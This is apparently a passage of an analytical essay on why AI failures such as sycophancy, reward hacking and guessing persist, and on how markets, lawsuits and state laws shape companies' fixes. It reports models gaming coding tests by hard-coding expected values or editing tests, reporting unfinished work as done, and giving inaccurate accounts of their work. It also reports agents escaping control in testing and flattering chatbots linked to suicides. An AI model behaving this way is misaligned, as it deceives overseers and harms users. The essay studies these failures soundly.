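A developer can also improve its ranking without changing how its model handles uncertainty, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that became LM Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that visitors to the site vote without knowing which models they are comparing, and the site turns their votes into scores.

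*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of favoured companies test several models privately and submit only the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of its contests. The researchers also entered several versions on the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even by entering identical models.

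When a developer tests ten identical models and keeps the highest score, the gain is luck, because each score is partly chance and the highest is likely to be one that chance raised. For the best of ten normally distributed scores to be 100 points above the mean on average, the standard deviation must be about 65 points. Scores for nearly identical versions should vary much less than that, so a developer testing ten of them should expect a much smaller gain.

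Private testing is defensible because it helps a developer find its best version before release. If the site then scored the chosen version only on new votes, most of the luck would disappear. But any real tendency to please voters would remain, as it does when a company selects versions by user approval. Voters may also prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal, especially if they don't know the right answer.

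Some testers have tried to address a related problem, that developers tune their models to questions they have already seen. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private questions in its index "to prevent gaming". Its data show little sign of such tuning on AA-Omniscience, where 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Private questions also don't stop a developer from testing ten versions of a model and publishing one score. To prevent that, a leaderboard would have to publish the result of every version a developer submits.

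## When customers, courts and laws make companies keep a fix

Buyers can judge a model without leaderboards. A business that uses one to write software will usually find out whether the software works, and can cancel its subscription if it doesn't. This supports the optimistic view that people pay for models that do what they ask, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix unreliable ones. On that view, *C* in the earlier inequality (the revenue a company loses by making a fix) would be negative, and nobody would need to force the company to act.

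### Code written to pass the tests

Programming is the best example for this view. Developers often train coding models on tasks with automatic tests, and reward code that passes. Suppose the task is to write a program that adds tax to invoices, and the tests check three invoices. A model can earn the full reward with a program that recognises those three invoices and returns their expected totals. This is reward hacking, because the program can't add tax to any other invoice.

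Anthropic disclosed in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly or changed the tests to match its own output. Anthropic attributed this behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It released the model in February 2025 with only partial remedies, and programmers soon complained.

Three months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its next two models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take such shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them.

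Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on tasks it had chosen. It had also found the problem before any customer complained, so the complaints may only have made the fix more urgent. But the company included the reduction in its launch announcement, which suggests it saw the fix as a selling point.

Subtler kinds of reward hacking have lasted longer. For example, Redwood Research saw models report unfinished jobs as finished, and GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work may be another case. A customer can catch the invoice program by trying a fourth invoice, but a gap in a large project may stay hidden for months. Customer pressure may therefore have mainly reduced the kinds of reward hacking that customers could see. Another explanation is that models now take on longer jobs, which give them more to skip.

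### When customers can punish a fault

A fault costs a company customers only if the people who pay for the product suffer from the fault, notice it, trace it to the product, and can switch to something better. We can write the revenue that the fault drives away as

*L = a × b × c × d × V*

where *V* is the yearly revenue from customers whose use of the product produces the fault, *a* is the share of that revenue from customers who suffer the harm themselves, *b* is the share of those who notice it, *c* is the share of those who trace it to the product, and *d* is the share of those who then leave. If the fault also attracts revenue *G*, then removing it costs the company *C = G − L*.

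Suppose a coding model brings in $500 million a year from customers affected by a fault, and the four shares are 90%, 50%, 80% and 50%. The company loses $90 million of that revenue because of the fault. If only 5% of customers notice the fault, rather than 50%, the loss falls to $9 million, although the code is just as bad. Because the shares are multiplied together, one very low share almost removes the pressure even if the others are high.

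The table gives a rough judgement of how four failures described so far meet these conditions.

| Failure | Payer suffers | Payer notices | Payer traces it to the model | Payer can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that only passes the tests | Yes | Usually soon | Usually | Easily, in many coding tools |
| Part of a job skipped and reported as done | Yes | Often late | Less often, if others have since changed the work | Easily, in many coding tools |
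| Flattering personal advice | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, but may prefer to stay |
| The attack on Hugging Face | No | Only through public reports | Yes, after an investigation | Yes, but has little reason to |

Flattery meets several of the conditions poorly. Users may enjoy it, so *G* can be positive. They often don't notice it, and some of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Advertisers are the paying customers on ChatGPT's free plan. They don't suffer from bad advice given to users, though they lose their audience if those users leave.

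Switching also helps only if a rival's product is better. The leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested all tended to flatter users, so someone who left one for another would probably still have been flattered. And a chatbot that remembers years of conversations is harder to leave than a coding model that a programmer can change from a menu.

Published tests could help by showing buyers faults they would otherwise miss, but they would do less about faults that people like. For example, some subscribers asked for GPT-4o back after OpenAI had publicly called one of its updates sycophantic. Adults can reasonably choose a warmer chatbot, but their choice doesn't reflect the harm to other people.

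So the optimistic argument is right about an important class of failures, probably including most of those that stop a model from doing paid work. It gives little reason to expect companies to fix faults that customers enjoy or can't see, or whose harm customers pass on to others.

### How liability changes the calculation

Liability can make a company pay for harm that doesn't cost it customers. In the earlier inequality, liability raises *s*, the share of the harm the company expects to pay for. That share depends on how many injured people sue, how often they win, and how much of their loss the court awards them.

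The earlier fix costs $100 million in revenue and prevents $400 million of harm. If people who suffer half of the harm sue, and they win full compensation 40% of the time, *s* is 20%. The fix then saves the company only $80 million in compensation, so the company drops it. If a court ruling against another developer makes similar cases easier to win, and the success rate rises to 60%, *s* becomes 30%. The fix then saves $120 million, and the company keeps it.

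The legal theory also affects the cheapest way for a company to avoid paying damages. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective design even if it was careful, so it has a reason to change the design. Under negligence, it has to take reasonable care. If the claim is that it failed to warn people, it may be able to add a warning and leave the product unchanged. If the claim is deception, it can stop saying that the product is safe. Only some of these responses would make a chatbot less flattering.

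### The families' suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. According to TechSpot, they call ChatGPT a defective product in their complaint and accuse OpenAI of failing to warn parents and "prioritizing corporate profits over child safety". They are suing for product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

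OpenAI denies responsibility. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its safety filters. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the family's lawyer replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

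These accounts disagree about who should have prevented the harm. If courts accept that users who get around a filter are responsible for what follows, *s* will be low for the users who most need protection. If courts reject that argument, developers will have to plan for people who rephrase a request until it works. Counting referrals to crisis services can't resolve this disagreement, because a chatbot could refer someone 100 times and still give dangerous replies in between.

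More families sued in November 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin after the upgrade to GPT-4o. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits in California and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

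The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion behind the consolidation order discussed eight cases, five of them for wrongful death. Four of the eight argued negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as proof of carelessness. New safety laws could therefore strengthen private suits as well as bring fines. The plaintiffs in the 12 cases allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

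OpenAI also faces claims about violence against other people, who never agreed to its terms of use. In April 2026, a federal judge let a case proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself, finding that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). This procedural ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

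In an earlier case, a family sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling gave plaintiffs some encouragement, but claims that survive this stage can still fail at trial.

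The families' cases against OpenAI were still unresolved when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on them on 1 December 2026. More families had sued in October, including the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs, accuses OpenAI of negligence in Mathias's death.

Even if the families win, their suits will address only part of the harm. People sue over a death or a breakdown because the loss justifies years in court, but nobody is likely to sue because a chatbot took their side in an argument and so they never apologised. That harm is small for each person and hard to prove, but it could be large across hundreds of millions of users.

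### The states' investigation and suits

State attorneys general can pursue harms of this kind more easily, because consumer protection laws let them seek penalties from companies that mislead the public, without waiting for each injured person to sue. On 12 June 2026, 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and model sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

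The subpoena demands documents about both flattery and retention, which could show whether the company connected the two. It is not an accusation. If OpenAI has to disclose how it weighted users' ratings, or how it expected a less flattering model to affect return visits, investigators would have evidence that outside researchers have lacked. The public may not see that evidence unless it comes out in court.

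Florida had already sued on 1 June, the first state to do so. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as well as the company. According to PPC Land, its claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. At that maximum, 10,000 violations would cost $100 million, as much as the fix in the example. Per-violation penalties could matter even where a court can't put a value on the harm.

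A lawsuit can also affect a company before any judgment. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* pointed out that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, would have to disclose the case to investors as a risk. Investors may then ask about a fault that managers had ignored.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but the suits share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, citing dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with violence. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

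The states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. The flattery experiments pointed to a similar incentive, but the states also allege intent. It is easier to prove that a company trained on ratings that favour flattery than that it wanted people to become dependent, and OpenAI's own account describes the April 2025 failure as a mistake.

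OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to users' ages. It said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Those figures are better evidence about typical use than about serious harm, because that average is compatible with a small number of teenagers spending hours a day on ChatGPT.

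The company also called for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made a similar point about its limits for teenagers. The argument is fair, but it also serves a defendant's interests.

The states suing OpenAI want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court would find these limits much harder to supervise than the changes to ChatGPT, because researchers don't agree on a test of alignment.

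Texas also sued that month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Seven of the eight states that sued together have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California, whose attorney general is a Democrat, sued on 16 November (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

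California's case concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not how ChatGPT talks to people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed before safety, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance.

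The complaint argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from a company's experiments. Economists make the same objection to externalities. Hugging Face was not involved as OpenAI's customer, so it could not punish the company by switching to a rival. If California wins, developers would have to consider the danger to outsiders when deciding how to test a model, even one they never release.

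### Which decisions the new laws affect

A lawsuit usually comes after the harm, but a safety law can require a company to act before harm occurs. The table compares five sets of rules by the decision each affects.

| Rule | Training targets | Release date | Disclosure | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Only indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes | No |
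| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No | No | Yes | Every year from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | No | Limited | Yes |

SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs. As signed, it requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Companies must also maintain a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

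A company may retrain its model to comply with the procedure on suicide, but a filter could also be enough. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that an earlier version of the bill would have restricted "variable rewards", unpredictable treats such as special messages or new storylines that keep people coming back. Legislators removed that restriction before they passed the law. It came closest to addressing the incentive behind flattery, though it would not have stopped a company from training on thumbs-up ratings.

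SB 53, also in force since January 2026, addresses much larger disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

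The duty to follow the framework turns a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law would have let Anthropic drop its commitment to pause in this way, for example. The prospect of a fine also gives companies a motive to promise less in the first place.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. The governor signed the act on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

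A $1 million fine is 1% of what the fix in the example would cost, so it isn't enough by itself to make a large company give up that revenue. These fines make more sense as a way to discourage companies from hiding information. Once a company has to report an incident, customers, investors and families' lawyers can act on it, and their reactions could cost the company far more than the fine.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. At the current pace of releases, several generations of models will come out before the first audit.

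The White House Accord moves faster but is voluntary. Its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. The Accord imposes no fines, but a company that breaks it risks its reputation and its standing with the government. A state might also accuse the company of deception if it has told customers that it complies.

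None of these rules specifies how much weight a developer should give users' ratings, or how long it should test a model before releasing it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency measures and argues that they are no longer enough. He wants mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block or reverse a release, which would directly affect release dates.

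His proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. It doesn't cover sycophancy, so even this stricter law would leave everyday flattery to customers, courts and consumer protection. There is a good argument for limiting such a strong power to a few dangers, since officials could abuse a general power to block models they dislike.

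### Whether companies changed their products

Character.AI made the clearest change. In October 2025, a year after the first family sued, it announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Teenagers were an important part of its audience, so the company was giving up business. Outside pressure was a likely cause, since the company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

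The dates are less clear evidence that legal pressure led OpenAI to make changes. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the same month Meta settled with the states. Those measures may well be responses to legal pressure. But OpenAI had already introduced break reminders in early August 2025, before the Raines sued.

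GPT-5's lower rate of overt praise is the largest reduction in flattery for which there is good evidence. No suit against OpenAI can have caused it, because GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, 19 days before the Raines filed theirs. OpenAI might have been anticipating suits, since Character.AI already faced one, but public ridicule in April and OpenAI's own research are at least as plausible as causes. The later suits could still help keep the fix in place by making it more expensive to bring the flattery back.

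The changes that came after the suits mostly concern children, crises and time spent on the product, which fits the harms that plaintiffs describe. We can't tell from these changes whether OpenAI changed how it rewards agreement in ordinary conversations with adults.

It is too early to judge most of the laws. New York's and Illinois' have not taken effect, and the Accord's first deadline has not passed. California's have been in force for 11 months, but a published framework does not show that a company trained a model differently. OpenAI slowed Astra's development under its own framework in August 2026, but it had adopted that framework years before SB 53, so the law may have added little to the decision.

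A better test would compare products in places with different rules. If a company gave break reminders only to teenagers in California, that state's law would be the obvious reason. But companies often prefer to run one version everywhere, which spreads the benefit of a law and makes its effect harder to measure.

### Objections to lawsuits and regulation

Some compliance may be only for show. A chatbot can remind a teenager to take a break and then continue the conversation as soon as the teenager dismisses the message. An auditor can confirm that a safety team exists without finding out whether it has ever delayed a release. In Gan's model, audits reduced the danger by making labs do more safety research, and an audit that checks only paperwork would not do that. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting requirements for results, such as how often a model endorses a dangerous plan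 in a standard test. Developers might then train for the test, as they do for other benchmarks.

Another objection is that regulation favours large firms. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. New York's revenue threshold spares smaller developers, but it also exempts a small company that makes a very manipulative companion app, probably using someone else's model. SB 243 covers such companies because it applies to whoever offers the chatbot, whatever their size.

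Companies may also lose users to rivals outside the jurisdiction. State laws usually apply to anyone who serves customers in the state, so a foreign company that offers a chatbot in California should have to follow California's rules. But it is hard to enforce a judgment against a company with no American offices. Enforcement is even harder when a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, because people can run the model themselves, with no company operating it that could be made to fix the fault. This weakens rules about companion chatbots more than rules about business software, since businesses generally want a supplier they can hold to a contract.

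Liability can punish a company for looking for problems, which may be the most serious objection even though it is the least discussed. The eight states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and plaintiffs could likewise use its published estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis. A lawyer might reasonably advise the next company not to make such an estimate. Disclosure laws can counter this advice, but only for the harms they cover, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to measure how often its chatbot flatters people.

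## Whether "structural" should cover companies and markets

A company can sometimes end a failure without any advance in training. Character.AI, for example, barred teenagers from open-ended conversations with its characters. If a company's decision can end a failure, the company or its market may also have kept it going. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a failure structural, and the choice of word affects where people look for a remedy.

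### The narrow and broad definitions

On the narrow definition, a failure is structural only if it follows from how learning works, so every developer that uses the same kind of learning will face it, whatever its incentives. The errors that Kalai and colleagues predict about birthdays that rarely appear in training data are an example, because a charity that pretrained a model would face them as much as a company would.

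On the broad definition, a failure is structural if any lasting arrangement keeps producing it, whether that is a learning algorithm, a bonus scheme, a release procedure, competition between rivals or a gap in the law. This definition includes everything the narrow one does and adds only failures whose lasting cause is something other than the learning algorithm, such as flattery that keeps returning because a company keeps the same growth target.

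The best argument for the narrow definition is that researchers need a word for failures that good intentions can't fix. If sycophancy is structural in this sense, someone has to find a different way to train models. If it is structural in the broad sense, changing a bonus scheme might be enough, and a researcher who didn't know which sense was meant could spend years on the wrong problem. Narrow claims are also easier to check, because outsiders can train small models and see whether a failure appears, but they usually can't see how a company pays its managers.

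The best argument for the broad definition is that "structural" is useful mainly as a prediction that a fix won't last. Someone who calls flattery an artifact will expect one good fix to end it. But if the growth target stays, the fix may fail for reasons that no study of the learning algorithm would reveal. A regulator choosing between a single repair and years of supervision needs to know about every lasting cause, including those outside the model.

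### Accidents that come back

The broad use of "structural" is older than modern AI. It owes a lot to sociologists who studied industrial accidents and thought investigators were too quick to blame the operator or the faulty part.

Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and where a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can correct it. Adding safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

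*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow is too pessimistic, because designers can make a system simpler or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that they can usually correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous.

Perrow's theory explains unexpected accidents, so it only partly fits the ChatGPT update of April 2025. The update combined several changes that did harm only together, as in the accidents he described, but a company's wish for more return visits is not unexpected. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Perrow's work, he left out the main harms of burning fossil fuels because they are diffuse and happen by design. Flattery that keeps users coming back resembles that pollution more than a nuclear meltdown.

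Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle is more useful here. The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing everyone on board. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, although the design allowed none. They studied the first case, decided that the seal had enough margin to tolerate it, and used that decision as a precedent for the next case. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she worked through the documents and rejected the simpler account given by the press and the official inquiry, in which managers knowingly overrode their engineers to keep to the schedule.

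NASA then created a new safety office, included engineers at every level of the prelaunch review, and promised to put safety before the schedule. Seventeen years later it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam hit the wing. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to treat the damage as routine maintenance.

In a chapter that NASA (2006) published, Vaughan explains why the changes failed. The inquiry had told NASA to match its goals to its resources, but the White House and Congress controlled the resources. The new safety office did not get the direct authority the inquiry had recommended, and local safety offices still depended on money from the activities they were supposed to check. When budgets tightened, NASA cut its safety staff again, as it had before Challenger.

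This is the strongest evidence for the broad definition. O-rings and foam have almost nothing in common as engineering problems. Someone who looked only at the hardware could have called each an artifact with its own repair, and would have had no reason to expect the second accident. Replacing the people might not have helped either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) warns that removing staff "gives the false impression that the problems have been solved". It also says that after a public failure, an organisation typically puts safety first for a while, then memories fade and outside pressure pulls it back to its old goals.

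OpenAI's reported growth target of October 2025, which came six months after it withdrew the flattering update, fits the beginning of that pattern. The burden of proof also shifted in both cases. On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers asked worried engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, although engineers normally had to prove that it was safe. OpenAI's testers likewise had only a feeling to set against the numbers from an A/B test. The company's later promise to block launches over bad behaviour would rightly return the burden to proving that a launch is safe.

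The shuttle evidence is limited to two accidents at one agency. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in the Board's report that compares them, so the report does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. NASA was also not a company. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses Challenger as an example of a disaster that happened when competition was low, since the space race had largely ended by 1986. An organisation can therefore sustain a failure with little market pressure, which is a good reason to treat organisations and markets as separate causes.

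### Where AI researchers put the cause

In 2019, most writers divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They proposed also examining the pressures that shaped earlier decisions, which they called a structural perspective. Their test is to imagine changing one person's behaviour. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause is probably structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

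The main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

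The example shows why incentives matter, but it doesn't fit the paper's test very well, because a single engineer who insisted on keeping the brake on might have prevented the crash. A better question is whether another engineer under the same pressure would also have turned it off. We can't tell from one crash, because the answer depends on what many people do in similar positions.

Later writers have classified companies and markets in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues call the race between developers a structural cause, but they put organisational failings under accidents. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks (those that arise as AI becomes part of society). They place competition and corporate indifference outside these categories, as "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe.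 The term "amplifier" fits flattery well, because people's ratings would favour some flattery even without a market.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. A phishing email, for instance, may be an ordinary message with a link to a harmful page. A model that writes only the message has no information about the page, so no amount of training will let it refuse exactly the right requests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking.

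Part of the essay's argument does apply to flattery. Telling someone that quitting their job sounds like the right call is good advice if they have savings and another offer. Klem and Peters also found that some of ChatGPT's flattery seems to come from the app around the model. But a developer can also reduce flattery by changing the model itself. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, sensibly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings.

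One reading of the April 2025 failure goes further and treats ChatGPT's flattery as an alignment problem outside the model. OpenAI could make GPT-4o less flattering, and eventually did. On this reading, the company's product goals conflicted with safety, and what users clicked on conflicted with what they would have wanted on reflection. If so, a company could control its models perfectly and still release harmful ones, because it would be controlling them for the wrong purpose.

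This argument is persuasive for the most extreme flattery, which OpenAI withdrew within days, but less persuasive for subtler kinds. Developers still lack a reliable detector for those, and even a company with no interest in growth would have to build one.

### Three questions for any failure

Instead of deciding in general whether companies and markets count, we can ask three questions about each failure:

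1. Does a better training method remove it while incentives stay the same?
2. Do different incentives remove it while the method stays the same?
3. Does it return after a single fix?

In the second question, "the method stays the same" means that nobody invents a new method and the company only chooses differently among those it already has, for example by giving users' ratings less weight. For a social media feed, the method is how the company ranks posts, and for shortened testing it is how the developer tests.

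The answer to both the first two questions can be yes. Uber could have prevented the crash with a brake that gave fewer false alarms, because its engineers would then have had no reason to turn it off. It could also have done so by rewarding them for leaving the existing brake on.

The table applies the questions to five failures, using the evidence from earlier sections. "Missing" means no evidence is good enough to support an answer.

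| Failure | Better method, same incentives | Different incentives, same method | Returns after a single fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Partly. Claude's rate in relationship advice halved after Anthropic added new training data, though other things changed too. | Missing | Not so far for extreme flattery. Missing for subtler kinds. |
| Feed ranking | Partly. Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced anger in a test. | Missing. Meta's settlement limits teenagers' time more than it limits ranking. | Missing |
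| Shortened testing | Partly, in theory. Automated tests save time but can miss faults that develop slowly. | Suggestive. OpenAI held back models after incidents, but it had also learned of new dangers. | Missing |
| Guessing | Partly. Models made fewer errors when they abstained if two of their answers disagreed. | Missing. Google's rate fell after a scoring change, but its methods may have changed too. | Missing. Some companies' rates fell and rose again, but we don't know of a fix that wore off. |
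| Reward hacking in coding | Partly. Anthropic reported a 65% reduction in shortcuts. | Missing. Customers complained, but Anthropic already knew of the problem. | Unclear. Subtler kinds persist, but may never have gone away. |

The column on methods has the most evidence because researchers can run experiments on models. The column on incentives has hardly any because researchers can't assign half of the AI companies to rely on advertising and the other half on subscriptions, and companies don't publish what they pay managers for. So the claim that incentives keep these failures going depends mostly on theory, documents and people's accounts of how decisions were made.

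OpenAI could test whether advertising makes its models more sycophantic, because some of its plans carry advertisements and others apparently don't. It could run the same sycophancy test on each plan every month. If flattery rose only on the plans with advertisements, advertising would be a likely cause. If the rates stayed equal, we would learn less, because the company may use the same model for everyone.

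None of the five failures has clearly returned after a fix in the way that NASA's did. That is weaker evidence against the broad definition than it may seem, because Columbia came seventeen years after Challenger, while OpenAI withdrew its flattering update less than two years ago. Still, anyone who calls these failures structural in the broad sense is, for now, predicting that they will return.

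### Objections to the broad definition

Critics of the broad definition can object that it makes every failure structural, because every failure has some lasting arrangement in its history. The word would then no longer distinguish some failures from others. Even the goblins in OpenAI's models would count as structural, since the company had a commercial reason to offer a "Nerdy" personality.

The third question deals with most of this. OpenAI deleted the reward that favoured goblins and has no business reason to restore it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a reward while tidying up their code. Overnight, the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The company had no incentive to produce such a model, and correcting the sign fixed the problem. A lasting arrangement should count as a structural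 cause only if we have reason to think it would produce the failure again.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, instead treats "structural" as a way of looking at any risk, not as a category of risks. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but we can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives changed. In a later comment, the post's main author was less sure that the term was needed at all, and suggested simply remembering that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of the three.

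A more serious worry is that the broad definition excuses managers who could have chosen otherwise. This came up in a discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). Krueger, an AI researcher, disliked the word "accident" because it makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that "structural" seemed worse in this respect, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that without the word "structural" people would think developers only needed to be more careful.

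Both are right about how the words sound, but explaining a decision doesn't have to excuse it. The Columbia board blamed NASA's whole system and still wrote, "Leaders create culture. It is their responsibility to change it." Whether something looks like a structure or a choice also depends on a person's position. An engineer may have to treat a target of 5% more daily users as fixed, even though an executive chose it. Naming the target therefore helps identify who is responsible.

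Responsibility also depends on what people knew. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the distinctions lawyers make, from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accidents. OpenAI described its April 2025 failure as a mistake and had no test that would have caught it. If the company brought back the same reward now and the same flattery followed, it could hardly call the result unforeseeable, even if the commercial pressure were unchanged.

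Developers in the same market also behave differently. Their models guess at widely different rates, and in 2026 some companies delayed models while others went ahead. Those delays show that Hendrycks and colleagues overstate the power of competition when they write that the values of safety-minded employees "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

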